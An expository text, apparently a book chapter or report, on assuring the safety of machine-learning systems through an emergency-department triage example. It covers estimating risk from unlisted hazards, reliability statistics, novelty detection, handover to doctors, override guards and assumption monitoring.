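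A team can always avoid the separate mistake of claiming that its list is complete. After AIDS and SARS, anybody could have seen in 2018 that "every dangerous cause of breathlessness is on this list" was unjustified. The team could instead have written that some patients will have causes outside the list, and that the specification guarantees nothing for them. With that statement in place of D2, R no longer follows from D and S, so the hospital can see the gap and decide what to do about those patients.

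A false claim of completeness also causes problems before any new disease appears. Developers who believe the list is complete have no reason to add an output for unknown causes, and they may drop old records with unlisted diagnoses as data errors. These omissions are avoidable, unlike the omission of a disease that has not yet appeared.

An omission can also change category over time. Leaving COVID-19 off the list was unavoidable in 2018. By mid-2020, doctors everywhere knew about the disease, so a manufacturer that still shipped the old list without a warning had made an avoidable mistake. The same applies between projects. In four of the post-launch misunderstandings, the spacecraft teams decided that their own mission needed no change but reported that the same thing could happen on a future one. Once such a report exists, the problem is foreseeable for later teams.

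## Estimating the risk from hazards nobody has listed

A hospital that accepts that its list of causes is incomplete will want to know how many patients fall outside it. It can't count cases of a disease that has not appeared yet, but it can use past records to put an upper limit on how common an event missing from them can be, and to estimate how often something new will turn up.

### Known and unknown scenarios

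Carmakers face the same problem. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), deals with systems that can be dangerous even when nothing in them is broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether people know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. For the emergency department in 2018, the four groups might have looked like this, although only hindsight can fill in the bottom row:

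| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cold, marked routine | A clot with a normal X-ray |
| Unknown | A new virus that causes only a mild cough | COVID-19 |

Engineers are supposed to make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe by changing the system, and to shrink the group of unknown ones by testing. When a test reveals a new hazardous scenario, it joins the known group and engineers can address it. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the size of a group is the number of scenarios in it, not the risk; one common scenario can do more harm than a thousand rare ones.

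For unknown scenarios, the standard calls for statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. It suggests 16 ways to evaluate that risk, but according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

### An event absent from 3,000 cases

Suppose staff test 3,000 breathless patients for carbon monoxide poisoning and find none. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, that is about 5 per cent, and for higher rates it is lower still. The hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. For n cases, the limit is

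p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. In a department with 10,000 breathless patients a year, the clean record is still compatible with almost ten poisonings a year.

ISO 21448 includes the same formula as an example of how to decide when a road test can stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through it. If the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is one event per million kilometres, the car must drive about three million kilometres without one to pass. If one occurs, the team can't simply drive further, because repeated chances to pass would let through more bad systems than the 5 per cent limit allows. A team can plan from the start to tolerate one event, but it then needs about 4.7 million kilometres.

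The rule works for any kind of event that the team defined before looking at the records, including a group such as "any of these 50 diseases". It does not work for "everything that did not appear", because the team can only define that group by looking at the records. Its members are absent by definition, so their absence is not evidence that the group is rare.

### Kinds that appeared once

Good–Turing estimation, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, addresses that group directly. Suppose the 3,000 records include 12 kinds of incident that each appeared exactly once. Take one record out and check whether its kind of incident occurs in the other 2,999. If the record is one of those 12, its kind would have been new to somebody who had seen only the others. Repeating this for every record gives 12 surprises in 3,000 attempts. The estimated probability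 that the next patient has an unseen kind of incident is therefore

12 / 3,000 = 0.4 per cent,

or about 4,000 patients in a million. This is four times the 0.1 per cent that somebody would get by misapplying the rule of three. It is also imprecise, since another 3,000 records could easily contain 8 or 16 such kinds, which would give 0.27 or 0.53 per cent.

The method can distinguish between situations that look alike in a simple count. Two hospitals might each have an unlisted incident in 1 patient in 1,000, with a single cause behind all of them at the first hospital and 1,000 causes at the second, each affecting one patient in a million. Both can expect about three incidents in 3,000 patients. If the first hospital records three incidents of the same kind, no kind has appeared just once, so the estimate for unseen kinds is zero, and fixing that cause solves the problem. If the second records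 three different kinds, its estimate is 0.1 per cent. Fixing all three lowers its rate only from 1,000 incidents per million patients to 997, and finding half of the causes would take about 690,000 patients, or 69 years of records.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the possibility that most dangerous situations for a self-driving car belong to one of many rare kinds. Finding enough of these kinds may then cost more than any company can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

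The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides incidents into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured how much of a data set falls into kinds with too few examples. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, that share rose when they divided the same data into 78 kinds, based on activity, sensor tilt and intensity of movement, instead of 14 based on activity alone. In another data set, of 275 hospital admissions, about 95 per cent had a main diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times. This shows how thinly a small set of records covers a detailed list, but it is not an estimate of unseen diagnoses, since it includes codes that appeared up to four times.

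A hospital could manipulate the estimate through its choice of how to sort incidents into kinds. If it records every incident as "wrong mark", there is only one kind, and the estimate falls to zero once two incidents have occurred. If it includes the patient's age and the nurse's name, nearly every incident becomes its own kind, which raises the estimate. A sensible rule is to group two incidents together if the same precaution would prevent both, and to settle the kinds before counting.

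### What a run without failures predicts

A hospital may care less about the software's failure rate than about whether it will run for the next year without a serious failure. Bloomfield and Rushby give a discouraging rule for such predictions. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without one are about even. They cite Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) for this rule.

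One way to derive the rule is to treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. For separate cases instead of hours, the probability that the next n succeed after n successes is then

(n + 1) / (2n + 1).

For 3,000 patients without a failure, this gives a probability of 3,001 / 6,001, or just over 50 per cent, that the next 3,000 will also have none. The result is consistent with the rule of three. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent is only just compatible with 3,000 successes, but at that rate the next 3,000 patients would almost certainly include a failure.

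The rule makes testing alone infeasible for systems that must be extremely reliable. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Engineers usually do have other information, because they have examined the design. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this with the test results. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) start with the probability p₀ that the software has no relevant faults. If it does have faults, it fails in each case with an unknown probability q. The probability of surviving n cases is

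p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Dividing this expression for n + m cases by the same expression for n gives the probability that the next m cases succeed after n successes. Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes this probability lowest. A large q would probably have caused a failure during the first n cases, and a tiny q would probably not cause one in the next m, so the worst value lies in between. For p₀ = 95 per cent and n = m = 3,000 patients, the worst value of q is about 1 in 4,250.

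After 3,000 successes, the formula gives these minimum probabilities of no failure:

| Prior confidence in no faults | Next 3,000 patients | Next 30,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 15.7% |

The top row matches Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that, with 95 per cent prior confidence, n hours without failure support a prediction of about another 10n failure-free hours. Most of the support for that prediction comes from the prior confidence, because the worst-case figure would have been 95 per cent even with no testing.

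The same reasoning reduces the testing a self-driving car needs. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), 69 million miles without a death are enough for high confidence. An analysis by the research organisation RAND that used no prior confidence required 275 million.

Engineers can also extend their predictions in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a new system might need to run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few copies are in use. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would support a prediction for that year, and each successful year would support a prediction for a larger fleet. Early users bear more risk than later ones under this plan, but the risk has to be acceptable from the start.

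The prior confidence is hard to justify for learned systems. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand a learned function well enough to be confident that it has no faults. The hospital could reasonably have 95 per cent confidence in its short hand-written oxygen rule, but not in the ranking function, which made known errors in testing.

A weaker form of prior confidence can still help. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let the assessor assign probabilities to ranges of failure rates. Suppose the hospital has grounds to be 80 per cent confident that the function causes a serious incident in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. After 3,000 patients without a serious incident, their method gives at least a 70 per cent chance that the next 3,000 will also have none.

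### When future cases differ from past ones

All these calculations assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. A hospital that reviewed 3,000 breathless patients in 2019 would have found no COVID-19, and the rule of three would have put the share of such patients with the disease below 0.1 per cent. That limit was correct in 2019, but if one breathless patient in five had the disease the following April, the rate was then 200 times the limit. Good–Turing estimation would not have helped, because it covers only kinds of incident that were already occurring but were too rare to appear in the records, and COVID-19 did not yet exist in people.

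Moving the system to another hospital can break the assumption even if no new disease has appeared. A city hospital might find no cases of farmer's lung, a reaction to mouldy hay, among 3,000 patients, but a hospital in dairy country could not use that result.

A new software version also restarts the count, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. If the hospital retrains its software every month, each version sees only about 830 patients, so even with a perfect record, the rule of three can't bring the limit for one version below 0.36 per cent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe methods for carrying evidence over to a new version when there is good reason to believe it is at least as safe as the old one. Better average accuracy is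 not a good enough reason, because a retrained function may still make more errors in a small group of patients.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose a faulty boiler poisons a family of three, who arrive at the hospital together. Their kind of incident now appears three times instead of once, so it drops out of the Good–Turing count and the estimate falls from 12 / 3,000 to 11 / 3,000, even though the hospital has learned little more than it would have from one of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be dependent and other evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can eventually reduce the confidence that a cautious assessor should have.

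Finally, the estimate depends on staff noticing incidents. If they recognise only half of them, a record of 3,000 patients with no incidents supports a limit of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study considers a safety monitor in a car, which can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake. If the log records a failure but not its type, even a cautious analysis can produce a dangerously optimistic result. It can also be hard to establish afterwards whether the monitor was right. When it brakes and nobody is hurt, investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. A hospital has the same problem when a patient marked urgent gets immediate treatment and recovers.

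### Frequency without severity

The Good–Turing estimate of 4,000 new incidents per million patients does not measure their severity. If one in ten incidents is fatal, 400 patients will die, but at a rate of one in 10,000 there will probably be no deaths.

For a known hazard, a team can estimate the missing step. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that someone is exposed to it, that nobody can control the situation, and that the result is severe. A hospital can similarly observe how many wrong routine marks nurses catch, but it has no such observations for a kind of incident it hasn't seen. Nurses who catch nine in ten familiar errors may catch far fewer if the patient has a disease whose warning signs nobody knows.

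Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind of case by its consequences, for example giving a fall a weight of 1 and ordinary walking 0.2. This works for rare kinds that have names, but somebody has to guess the weight of an unseen kind. The most cautious choice is to treat every unseen incident as fatal. In the example, that means assuming 4,000 deaths per million patients, which no hospital would accept. It would therefore rule out software even if its unseen incidents were mostly harmless.

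### Whether the numbers mislead

Daniels and Tudor think that engineers should not use such statistics to predict software failures. Metal parts wear out, but a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. They describe a program that runs correctly 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run, when its counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor also worry about manufacturers who want to substitute a good service record for careful development.

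Standards differ on this issue. The general safety standard IEC 61508 includes a table based on the rule of three, while DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, does not let developers derive a failure rate from the rigour of their process.

Supporters of the statistics accept that programs are deterministic, but reply that it is uncertain when a program will receive an input that makes it fail. This fits the emergency department well, where the software may always respond the same way to a particular X-ray, but nobody knows which patients will arrive tomorrow.

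Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that refusing to calculate does not remove the uncertainty. They consider it "a benefit, not a defect" if the calculation shows that engineers have little basis for confidence before a system goes into use. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because how strong a claim can be justified depends on the system and the evidence.

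The leap-day example is a good argument against treating a clean record as a forecast, but the same arithmetic can still limit what a manufacturer may claim. Suppose a manufacturer tests its software on 5,000 patients without a serious incident and advertises a rate below 1 in 100,000. Even if every assumption is true, the test alone supports only a rate below about 1 in 1,700 with 95 per cent confidence. If any assumption is false, it supports only a weaker claim. Supporting the advertised rate at the same confidence would take 300,000 patients without a serious incident, or 30 years in this department.

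The manufacturer could try to make up the difference with other evidence, but it would have to state and defend that evidence. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation and Bayesian methods. All had significant gaps or weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

A manufacturer that publishes the 1 in 1,700 figure should also state the hospital, the dates and the software version. A doctor who knows that all 5,000 patients visited in 2019 can see why the figure does not cover COVID-19.

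## Requirements for cases the system was not built for

Knowing that about one patient in 250 will have a kind of problem missing from the records does not protect those patients, but a hospital can write requirements that cover them without naming their diseases. It can require the software to flag unfamiliar cases and pass them to a doctor, and add a simple rule that forces an urgent mark when a patient's vital signs are dangerous. It can also have staff check every month whether the assumptions behind the design still hold, and change the system when one fails.

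### Comparing a patient with the training data

A trained network turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. Novelty detectors usually work on those features. The developers run the training images through the network, record where the features fall, and measure how far a new patient's features lie from them. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

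d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here h is the new patient's list of features and μ is the average list for familiar patients. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The detector flags any patient whose distance exceeds a threshold.

Σ matters because a combination of ordinary values can be more unusual than a combination of extreme ones. If two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, a patient with values of 2 and 2 has a squared distance of about 4. A patient with values of 1 and −1 has a squared distance of 20, because these features almost always move together.

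The method can fail when the features leave out something that matters. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy", meaning that they learn to represent only what their training task requires. A network that has to tell pneumonia from heart failure needs features for shadows in the lungs and the size of the heart. A new disease that differs in some other respect can produce familiar features, and the distance then stays small. The man with carbon monoxide poisoning has a clear X-ray, like a healthy person's. His notes may mention that his whole family has headaches, but training on the listed causes did not require the network to represent that. Training on more varied data makes such gaps rarer, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter.

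Collecting data for a detector is also hard. Developers who can obtain novel cases will normally want to train the main function on them, and then the cases are no longer novel. Instead, developers usually leave some known diseases out of training and treat them as novel.

### When novelty detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that sees only familiar classes can learn to recognise data from unknown ones. "Out-of-distribution" is the technical term for such data. An expanded version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), scores a classifier h by

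R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

R_in is the classifier's average loss on familiar cases, R_out is its average loss on novel ones, and α is the weight on novel cases, from 0 to 1. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets closer and closer to the best available classifier as it receives more familiar examples. The same algorithm must do this for every α and every distribution in a stated collection.

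No algorithm can learn to recognise novel cases well under every possible distribution, because novel cases may overlap with familiar ones. Suppose some patients with bacterial pneumonia and all patients with a new infection show the same pattern on an X-ray. The software should answer "pneumonia" if the new infection accounts for one in a thousand patients with that pattern, but "unknown" if it accounts for half of them. The training records contain only patients with familiar diseases, so they are the same in both situations. The algorithm therefore produces the same classifier in both, and that classifier must be a poor choice in at least one.

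Ruling out overlap does not always make detection learnable. For fully connected neural networks, a standard type, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays meet that condition, because the number of possible images is enormous but finite. But learnability concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, so a realistic number of X-rays may not be enough. The theory gives more reason for optimism about detecting images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

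*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive when uniform learnability is relaxed to non-uniform learnability. Roughly speaking, uniform learnability requires one amount of training data that is enough for every situation, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the situation. This is less useful to a hospital than to a theorist, because the hospital doesn't know which situation it is in and so cannot tell whether it has collected enough data.

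### Tests on skin conditions and chest X-rays

Experiments on medical images show the same difference between subtle and obvious novelty. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They trained a classifier on the 26 most common skin conditions and tested whether it could flag rarer ones. The data contained 199 rare conditions, which the team divided so that no rare condition in the test appeared in training.

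A simple detector, which flagged cases where the classifier's highest probability was low, had an AUC of 0.72. The team improved on this by also training the classifier on 68 of the rare conditions, each with its own label meaning "not one of the 26". The best combination of five models reached 0.83. But when set to catch 95 per cent of the unseen conditions, it also flagged 61 per cent of the familiar cases. Detection kept improving as the team added more rare conditions to the training data, so adding still more might have helped.

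Chest X-rays have proved harder. Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, built a detector from networks that had learned to match medical images with text. It measures the Mahalanobis distance using features from several layers of the network, together with the image's similarity to descriptions of the familiar classes. The familiar images showed normal lungs or pneumonia. The team tested three kinds of novelty:

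| Novel images | AUC | Familiar images flagged when catching 95% of novel ones |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 1.00 | 0% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 0.999 | 0.2% |
| Chest X-rays with other findings | 0.66 | 85% |

The detector is excellent at recognising children's X-rays, so it could prevent staff from using the system on a child on a crowded night, a misuse the manufacturer has to foresee. It is poor at recognising adults with an unlisted disease, and its AUC for other findings fell to 0.57 with a different underlying network.

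The same detector separated healthy brain scans from scans with tumours almost perfectly. But the two groups came from different collections, so it may have recognised differences between the collections as well as the tumours. A high score can also come from an easy test. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99 per cent accuracy, but the test used 50 brain scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. The paper lists harder cases, such as brain scans with defects, as future work.

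*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin et al., 2026) describes a competition with a related task. Teams had to recognise six findings in chest X-rays without having trained on labelled examples of them. Models were scored on mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that show a finding above those that do not. A perfect model scores 1. The best team scored 0.585 on 30 familiar findings and 0.43 on the six withheld ones, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because the measure also depends on how common each finding is in the test. The task was still easier than recognising a new disease, because the models could use the findings' names, such as "goiter", and a disease that has not yet appeared has no name.

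The competition's training labels also contained a small closed-world assumption. If an X-ray's only abnormality was outside the 30 categories, its record had a "no" for every category. Dong and colleagues warn that such a record does not mean the patient was healthy.

### How many alarms are right

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, because novel cases are rare. If 0.4 per cent of patients are novel cases, in line with the earlier estimate for unseen kinds of incident, then 100,000 patients include 400 of them. A detector that catches 80 per cent of these cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other patients would give 320 true alarms, 80 misses and 4,980 false alarms, so only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

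The next table compares this invented detector with the published error rates, applied to the same 100,000 patients.

| Error rates | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 320 | 80 | 4,980 | 6.0% |
| Skin conditions | 380 | 20 | 61,154 | 0.6% |
| Chest X-rays with other findings | 380 | 20 | 84,660 | 0.45% |

At the chest detector's rates, a doctor who examined the flagged patients would find novel cases hardly more often than one who picked patients at random. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss far more novel cases. If the scores for novel and familiar cases follow bell curves of equal width, the detector, with an AUC of 0.66, catches only about 14 per cent of novel cases at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Under the same assumption, the hypothetical detector would need an AUC of about 0.96.

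The proportion of alarms that are correct depends as much on how common novel cases are as on the detector. In the dermatology data, about a fifth of cases had a condition outside the 26 common ones. With that share of novel cases, 28 per cent of the skin detector's alarms would be correct, even with its high rate of false alarms.

In a department with 10,000 breathless patients a year, the hypothetical detector would raise 530 alarms, or about three every two days, and 32 of them would be correct. That could be acceptable if each alarm takes a doctor five minutes to check, but not if it leads to a CT scan. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

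### Handing the case to a doctor

A flag helps only if somebody acts on it. The obvious action is abstention, in which the software gives no ranking and a doctor takes over. Let q be the probability that the software's answer is wrong, M the harm of a wrong answer, H the cost of the handover, and e the probability that the doctor is wrong too. Answering has an expected cost of qM, and handing over has an expected cost of H + eM. Handing over is therefore better when

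q > H / M + e.

If a handover is a fiftieth as bad as a wrong answer and doctors are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the software should abstain when its own chance of error exceeds 12 per cent. Both probabilities are doubtful for novel cases, because the software estimates its chance of error from familiar patients, and the doctor's chance of error rises if the doctor has never seen the disease either.

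A system can also gather more information before deciding whether to answer or abstain. The National Academies describe a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, and give the object a wide margin if it might move. Similarly, the emergency department software could request a second X-ray or a blood test while a nurse watches the patient.

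Some designs skip abention and rely on doctors to notice when the software is wrong. Experiments suggest that this is unsafe. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested it in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), using almost the same task as the invented system's. They asked 457 US clinicians to judge from written cases, including chest X-rays, whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. A model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the biased model barely helped, as their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help.

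Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms after giving them suggestions presented as coming from AI. The least experienced group chose the right category for 80 per cent of the images when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

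Training may not be enough either. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Those who received correct advice from a language model scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases, compared with 73 per cent for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in some cases.

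All three experiments used prepared cases instead of patients in a ward, and the researchers chose how often the software was wrong. The experiments measured how doctors respond to a wrong answer, not how they respond when the software abstains. Abstention may work better, because it gives the doctor no wrong diagnosis to accept. For the same reason, software that abstains should hide its ranking of possible diagnoses. If the screen shows "unfamiliar case, probably pneumonia", the doctor may remember only "probably pneumonia".

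People and software can also divide work successfully. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. According to results published in 2025, this method found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced the reading work by 44 per cent. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial is not evidence for letting software dismiss patients without a radiologist. The trial also did not test the method on diseases that nobody had seen before.

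Bloomfield and Rushby describe two common failures of human supervision, ignoring an automatic system and trusting it completely. Frequent false alarms encourage the first, and a long run of correct answers encourages the second. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* gives advice based on an automatic drug pump in intensive care. Clinicians need regular practice doing the task themselves, a way to override the machine, and alerts rare enough to notice. The guidance also recommends introducing such a system gradually, starting in low-risk areas.

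In the emergency department, a handover from the software to a doctor is safer if the doctor can get information the software did not have, for instance by talking to the patient. The doctor also needs enough time and should form an opinion before seeing the software's output. A handover is unsafe if it only moves the patient into a longer queue. A train can stop when its controls fail, and everybody on board is usually safe, but a breathless patient keeps getting worse while the software abstains. The requirement therefore has to specify who takes the patient and within how many minutes.

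### A simple rule that overrides the software

The department can also protect patients whom the detector fails to flag. The hand-written oxygen rule is a guard, a separate component that checks the software's output and replaces it if it breaks a safety rule. A broader guard could also mark patients as urgent if they take at least 25 breaths a minute, have a pulse above 130, have a systolic blood pressure of 90 or less, or are newly confused. Each of these findings gets the highest score for its category in NEWS2, a scale that British hospitals use to detect patients who are getting worse. Like the oxygen rule, the broader guard would not depend on identifying the disease, so it could have helped patients with COVID-19 on the first day.

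Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such guards so that safety does not have to depend on the learned function. One of their examples is an AI-controlled drone that must stay within a fixed area. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position and can take over if the drone reaches the boundary, whatever the AI does.

A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can help when the main system cannot identify an object. An Uber test car first detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard would have needed only to detect something solid ahead, without identifying it. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board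 reported in 2019 that Volvo had simulated 20 variations of the accident with that system on, and that the car avoided the woman in 17 of them.

Guards interfere with normal operation, so developers are tempted to switch them off. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car that correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. They suggest adding a middle layer, which could have changed lanes "just in case". Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement, in which one system runs the plant efficiently, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the second fails. The second system reduces the number of expensive shutdowns, but the safety case depends on the third.

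In the hospital, the cost is again extra urgent marks, since many breathless patients breathe quickly, including some with a panic attack.

A guard cannot respond to anything it does not measure. The man with carbon monoxide poisoning can have a normal oxygen reading, and his breathing and blood pressure may remain acceptable until he is close to collapse. The rule also does not help with a tumour or a disease that worsens over weeks. Similarly, a guard that prevents collisions does not stop a driverless taxi from blocking a fire engine. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which such taxis obstructed emergency services.

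The guard must also get its information independently of the software. If both read the pulse from the same mistyped notes, both can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby point out the same weakness in some proposals for self-driving cars, in which a guard checks the car's planned movements against a map of its surroundings produced by the main system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian isn't on the map and the guard approves the movement.

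Using separate measurements does not guarantee that two checks fail independently. Suppose the software misses 10 urgent patients a year and the vital signs rule catches 70 per cent of urgent patients in general. The software probably misses patients who do not look very ill, and they are also more likely to have normal vital signs. If the rule catches only two of those 10, eight are missed by both, compared with the three expected if failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that there is no feasible way to prove that two such systems fail independently. The hospital can at least count how many of the software's past misses the rule would have caught.

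### Watching the assumptions

All these protections rest on assumptions that can become false after release. Poddey and colleagues propose assumption monitors, which are measurements that reveal when a specific assumption fails. A monitor should not depend on the model it is meant to check, or it may repeat the model's mistake. For the three assumptions in the hospital example, staff could use these:

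| Assumption | Measurement | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| D1: the software receives accurate notes and the right patient's image | Mismatches found when staff recheck a random sample | Stop using the software until the link works |
| D2: every patient who cannot safely wait has a listed cause | Final diagnoses outside the list, including "unknown" | Hide the ranking and investigate |
| D3: a doctor sees every urgent patient within nine minutes | Urgent patients who wait longer | Add staff or reduce false alarms |

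Some of the responses restore normal operation, which Poddey and colleagues call recovery. Others reduce what the system does in order to keep people safe, which they call degradation. Degradation requires preparation. For example, if the hospital hides the ranking, nurses must still know how to assess breathless patients without it.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related tool, the safety performance indicator, which gives warning before anybody is hurt. A car that is supposed to stay at least a metre from pedestrians can record every time it comes closer. Many such events in one car may mean a dirty sensor, while many across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or in the argument for its safety. A hospital could similarly record every patient whose mark a nurse overrides, even if the patient comes to no harm.

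A monitor detects large changes faster than small ones. If 0.4 per cent of the department's patients have an unlisted diagnosis, it would normally see about three such patients a month. If it investigated any month with at least eight, chance alone would cause an investigation about once every four years. If the true rate doubled, the monitor would take about three months on average to detect the change. If one patient in five suddenly had a new disease, the count would reach eight within two days, provided that doctors promptly recorded the cases as "unknown". The count would stay at zero if the hospital's form offered only the listed diagnoses.

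Hazard analysis can identify which conditions to measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. It starts from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian and traces the causes back to measurable conditions, such as rain, fog and lighting. While the car drives, a probabilistic network uses those measurements to estimate the current reliability of its object detector.

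They also used simulated drives to adjust the limits of safe conditions automatically. Some of the resulting rules look strange, such as one for heavy rain at higher speeds that classes visibility of up to about 2.6 kilometres as safe but clearer air as unsafe. This is probably an accident of the simulated drives, so an engineer should review such rules before a car uses them. The method also measures only conditions that the hazard analysis identified.

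Assumptions that nobody monitors can be false for years without causing harm. Suppose the software recognises very ill patients partly by the markings that a portable X-ray machine leaves on the image, because staff use that machine for patients who cannot stand. It correctly flags these patients as urgent, and every test supports the developers' belief that it recognises disease. Then the main machine breaks down and staff use the portable one for everybody, so the markings no longer indicate severe illness. Poddey and colleagues classify the period before the breakdown as valid by chance. They argue that only real-world observation can reveal such deviations, which neither the model nor the monitors cover.

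### From a discovery to a new version

Finding a novel case should lead to a better system, through a process the National Academies call the outer loop. Staff detect something new and work out what it is. Developers then collect examples, retrain the learned function and change the rest of the system to handle the new case. For a new infection, the last step might include a rule for isolating patients. The hazard analysis has to change too, because the new disease may make an old precaution useless.

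The loop can be slow. Guha Roy and colleagues treated a skin condition as common enough for ordinary training if they had at least 100 cases. If one in 1,000 breathless patients has a particular unlisted disease, a department that sees 10,000 breathless patients a year would need ten years to collect 100 cases. Twenty similar hospitals sharing their records could do it in six months. In the meantime, patients with the disease depend on the other protections.

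Manufacturers also learn from incident reports. In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about medical devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 82 per cent of the reports. Only 7 per cent concerned how people used the device, but these events were about four times as likely to have harmed somebody. This supports analysing the nurse and the software together. The reports cannot show how common each problem is, because an event is reported only if somebody notices it and suspects the device.

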